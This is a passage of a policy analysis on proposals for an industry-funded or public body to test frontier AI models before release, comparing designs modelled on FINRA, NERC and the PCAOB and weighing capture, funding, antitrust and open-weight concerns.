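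On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan for testing, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release", and passing would become a condition of sale once the tests had proved reliable. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. It would write tests with developers at first and later keep secret tests of its own. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

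Quarterly updates would be as frequent as those of the central-bank-style board described earlier. The voluntary phase is weaker because a developer could comply with its wording by sharing a model two days before release, which is too late for a proper test.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal, which carried the story, said that the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, and that its funding and the SEC's exact duties were unclear. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority over self-regulatory organisations.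 Congress has other models, such as FERC's authority over NERC.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by then Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under a single American-led system. But a draft executive order to set up a supervised body failed to win enough support within the administration, and the plan stalled.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing such a body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and audits. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

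The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The authority had apparently not launched by early December, and Congress had not created a supervisor for it.

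### Thomas's blueprint

Thomas published the most complete design for a supervised body on 30 July, when such a body still seemed likely. The body would need a law to make membership compulsory. Five features of the design have rough precedents in FINRA or NERC.

| Design choice | Hazard it addresses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority on the board | Developers write lenient rules for themselves | FINRA's 12 public and 10 industry governors |
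| Elected industry seats | One developer bends the rules against its rivals | Seven elected governors at FINRA |
| Levy on computing | Developers threaten to withhold money | NERC's charges, which follow electricity use |
| Engineers on loan from developers | The staff's knowledge goes out of date | NERC's drafting teams |
| Deadlines, with the supervisor's own rule as a fallback | The body stops updating its rules | FERC's orders and the SEC's power to amend rules |

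Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. These protections matter because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, any supervisor will follow the politics of the day. FINRA is weak evidence that an independent majority prevents capture. Its predecessor, the NASD, gained public governors while the SEC was watching it more closely, so nobody can tell which change helped more.

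Thomas's method of choosing the independent governors may undermine them. Each candidate would need the support of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas wants people whom developers respect, but the second requirement gives developers a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them. A candidate known to favour a strict pass mark for the hacking test might never get a seat. A rule could let the supervisor fill any seat left empty for, say, 90 days, though this would make the board somewhat less independent of politicians.

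Elections are meant to produce industry governors who represent more than one company. In an AI body with a dozen members, rather than FINRA's 3,000, a few large developers could agree on a slate and win every seat. FINRA reserves three elected seats for small firms, and an AI body could reserve one for its smaller members.

NERC's experience supports Thomas's rule that the supervisor, rather than the self-regulatory body, should decide who has to join. The threshold for joining would start at 10^26 training operations and later be replaced by a test of what a model can do.

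### Who pays, and who does the work

Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. If the body needed 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, Thomas's benchmark for their pay, a levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would cover their salaries. This improves on membership fees because no developer could shrink the budget by leaving or by complaining about a test result. NERC shows that such a charge can work, since its costs are spread over electricity use and consumers ultimately pay them. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much of the world's computing power, so some of the companies collecting the levy would have a strong interest in how the body spends it.

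Full-time staff would answer to the board, and developers would lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules. Every developer would name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee that reports directly to the board, as NERC's technical committee does. The body could require officers who sign off on tests to hold a licence, which it could revoke if they approved a bad test. That would give them a reason to resist an employer who wanted to release a model early.

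Borrowed engineers would keep the hacking test up to date, but they would also help choose its basic method. Large banks got most of what they wanted from Basel II by influencing its basic method. Permanent staff could instead write the test's method and have the borrowed engineers comment on it. NERC's drafting teams are both a precedent and a warning, because the companies' engineers wrote cybersecurity standards that let the companies decide the scope.

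Staff can also take secrets with them when they leave. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American companies, keeps its list of upcoming inspections confidential. Some of its employees leaked the list to the accounting firm KPMG around the time KPMG was hiring from the board, and American prosecutors brought charges in 2018. The secret tasks in a hacking test would be worth far more to a developer than that list was to KPMG. The body could replace the tasks whenever someone who had seen them left for a developer, which would be expensive but also keep the test fresh.

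### Deadlines for the private body

Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organisation, if left alone, serves its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping. The proposed remedy would give its supervisor both FERC's power to order a standard on a specific subject and the SEC's power to change rules itself. If the AI body missed the deadline for a request or responded poorly, the supervisor could impose its own rule.

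FERC's record suggests that standards get written largely because there is a deadline. NERC met both the 90-day deadline for physical security and the first deadline for wind and solar plants, although FERC could not have written either standard itself. But a deadline alone also encourages standard-setters to submit the weakest text that will be accepted as a response. Giving the supervisor the power to write a stricter standard would address that, provided developers believed it was able to write one.

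To write a good hacking test, a supervisor would need the kind of staff that the private body is meant to attract. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, separated from NIST, because CAISI already tests models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had left while these plans were under discussion. The SEC has decades of experience supervising private regulators but can't evaluate a model's ability to hack or help make a biological weapon. But even a supervisor without technical staff could keep a simple fallback ready, such as the outside examination suggested earlier for when a task list expires.

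Thomas also expects developers to help with enforcement, because each gains when the body holds a competitor to a rule it finds expensive. That is plausible for most rules, but less so for a lenient pass mark that suits all the developers. A similar shared interest kept Nasdaq's dealers quoting in even eighths of a dollar.

### The case for a public regulator

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that rule-makers need developers' expertise but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead proposes a public regulator that sets the standards after hearing from industry, government experts and independent researchers. The government could intervene in an emergency not anticipated in the standards, and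 a court would promptly review the intervention. The plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, according to ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*.

ARI would not let standards fall below a level already set. This would keep lobbyists from weakening them, but it would also prevent them from being loosened when the evidence supports it. The first rules for a new technology are often too strict in some respects and too lax in others. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened. Under ARI's rule, it would have had to keep precautions that no longer served a purpose.

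OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also calls for a larger public role, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. A bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, was circulating when OpenAI published its blueprint in June. The California bill SB 813 would have a state commission license private organisations to verify AI companies, and verified companies would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that participation would be voluntary, so careless developers could stay out.

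Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, argued in September 2026 that self-regulation should have only a narrow role. For the hacking test, a private body could maintain the tasks and scoring software, while a public agency decides who must take the test and what counts as passing. The private body would still have some influence over the result because it would choose the scaffold.

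Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give an agency high salaries, industry money and quicker procedures, but that it only ever gives this combination to self-regulatory organisations. The PCAOB is an awkward case for this argument because Congress took oversight of auditors away from the profession after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and gave it to this nonprofit. The PCAOB pays well above government rates and is funded by a charge on listed companies and brokers. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants, and the profession has no seats of its own.

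The drawback of this model is weaker independence from politicians. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021 and asked the next chair to resign in 2025, each time after a change of president. An AI regulator on this model would be better protected from developers than Thomas's body but more exposed to the White House, so the choice depends partly on whether developers or the White House seems more likely to weaken the hacking test.

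### Money, access and public trust

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a well-composed board is not enough. They warn of "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest change and pull the board away from the public's priorities. They would split the work into three separately funded parts. AI companies would not fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, but they would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations.

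An industry-funded evaluator has been compared to the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate the securities they were selling before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits Google's interim audits quite well, because each developer could hire an auditor it expected to be lenient. It fits a single compulsory body less well, because a developer that disliked the result could not switch to another evaluator.

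The strict rule on money would also exclude Thomas's levy, because much of the revenue would come from developers, who buy a great deal of computing. That leaves charities and Congress. Thomas considers congressional money too unstable, and charities would struggle to pay engineers $1 million a year. A small group that only wrote specifications could probably manage with less, so that part of the work might be affordable under the rule.

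Nguyen and colleagues would also have each developer commit, in a single agreement, to several years of funding and of access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. Testers currently get access one release at a time. FINRA and NERC offer little evidence on this point, because brokers and power companies must open their records to them by law. Thomas would give the AI body a similar power to inspect, and would require even models for internal use to pass its tests.

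They also doubt that anyone can yet measure a frontier model well enough to certify it, so they would certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead, and call early results provisional. This approach would hold up better as models change, but a test of a model's hacking ability could not stop the release of a dangerous model without a pass mark. A standards body could start by publishing scores, then set a pass mark once repeated runs gave stable results.

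They expect allied governments and the public to distrust an American industry body that ignores concerns such as jobs and privacy, and they would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the related complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Covering more issues would answer these critics, but the body would need experts in many more subjects, and its members would have more to disagree about.

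### Smaller rivals and open models

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies deciding who writes them. Smaller developers had already complained about being left out. The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August about oversight of frontier models, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies that could not see the resulting framework were unhappy.

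Supporters reply that the rules would apply to very few companies. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Thomas argues that compliance costs, which are significant for a small brokerage firm, are trivial for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model. FINRA's membership has shrunk from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to just over 3,000. Small brokers often blame the cost of its rules, though mergers and changes in the business probably explain some of the decline.

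The reply about cost doesn't settle the matter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hacking test might measure a closed model with its safeguards on. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a tester would reasonably examine it without them, and it would fail more often than an equally capable closed model. That difference may reflect a real danger, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models, so those companies should not decide how large it is.

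Thomas partly accepts this by giving the rules for open-weight models to the supervisor, which would test the models at public expense and register those that passed. Companies could use a registered model if they declared that they had not weakened its safeguards. Foreign developers would have no vote, and cloud companies could offer those developers' closed models only after the body had certified them. This protects open models from competitors' votes, but the developers of open models would have no vote either.

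The Cato Institute's essay proposes several smaller bodies instead, each supervised by the agency that already has expertise in its subject. The cybersecurity agency would supervise the body for hacking, and the health department would supervise the body for biology. CAISI would define which models were covered and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. With several bodies, no single group of companies would control every rule. But frontier models are general, so the same model would need approval from several bodies, which would be harder for a small developer to manage than for a large one.

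### Starting without a supervisor

NERC also began as a voluntary body. The industry founded it in 1968 after a large blackout, and its standards had no legal force for almost four decades. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments' investigation found that companies had violated NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties, and Congress did so in 2005.

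The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin in the same position. It could change its tests as soon as its board agreed, without waiting for the SEC or anyone else. But a developer that disliked a new test could refuse to run it or leave. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise about safety before new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Membership would help with that concern only if the competitors joined. As of April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety group.

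Competition law may limit what the members can agree on. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on private AI regulation, calls antitrust the central constraint, since a court could see rivals who jointly hold back products as a cartel. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Thomas points out that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims without a new law. The authority could probably publish test methods and incident reporting formats with little legal risk. An agreement to delay any model that failed the hacking test would be much riskier, and it is also the measure that most needs every developer to take part.

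Thomas expects developers that join such a body early to set norms that last after Congress formally recognises it. If so, the authority's first choices will matter more than its modest legal status suggests, and a later supervisor would inherit a test that three companies designed. The authority could reduce this risk by seating its independent majority before it writes the first version of the test.
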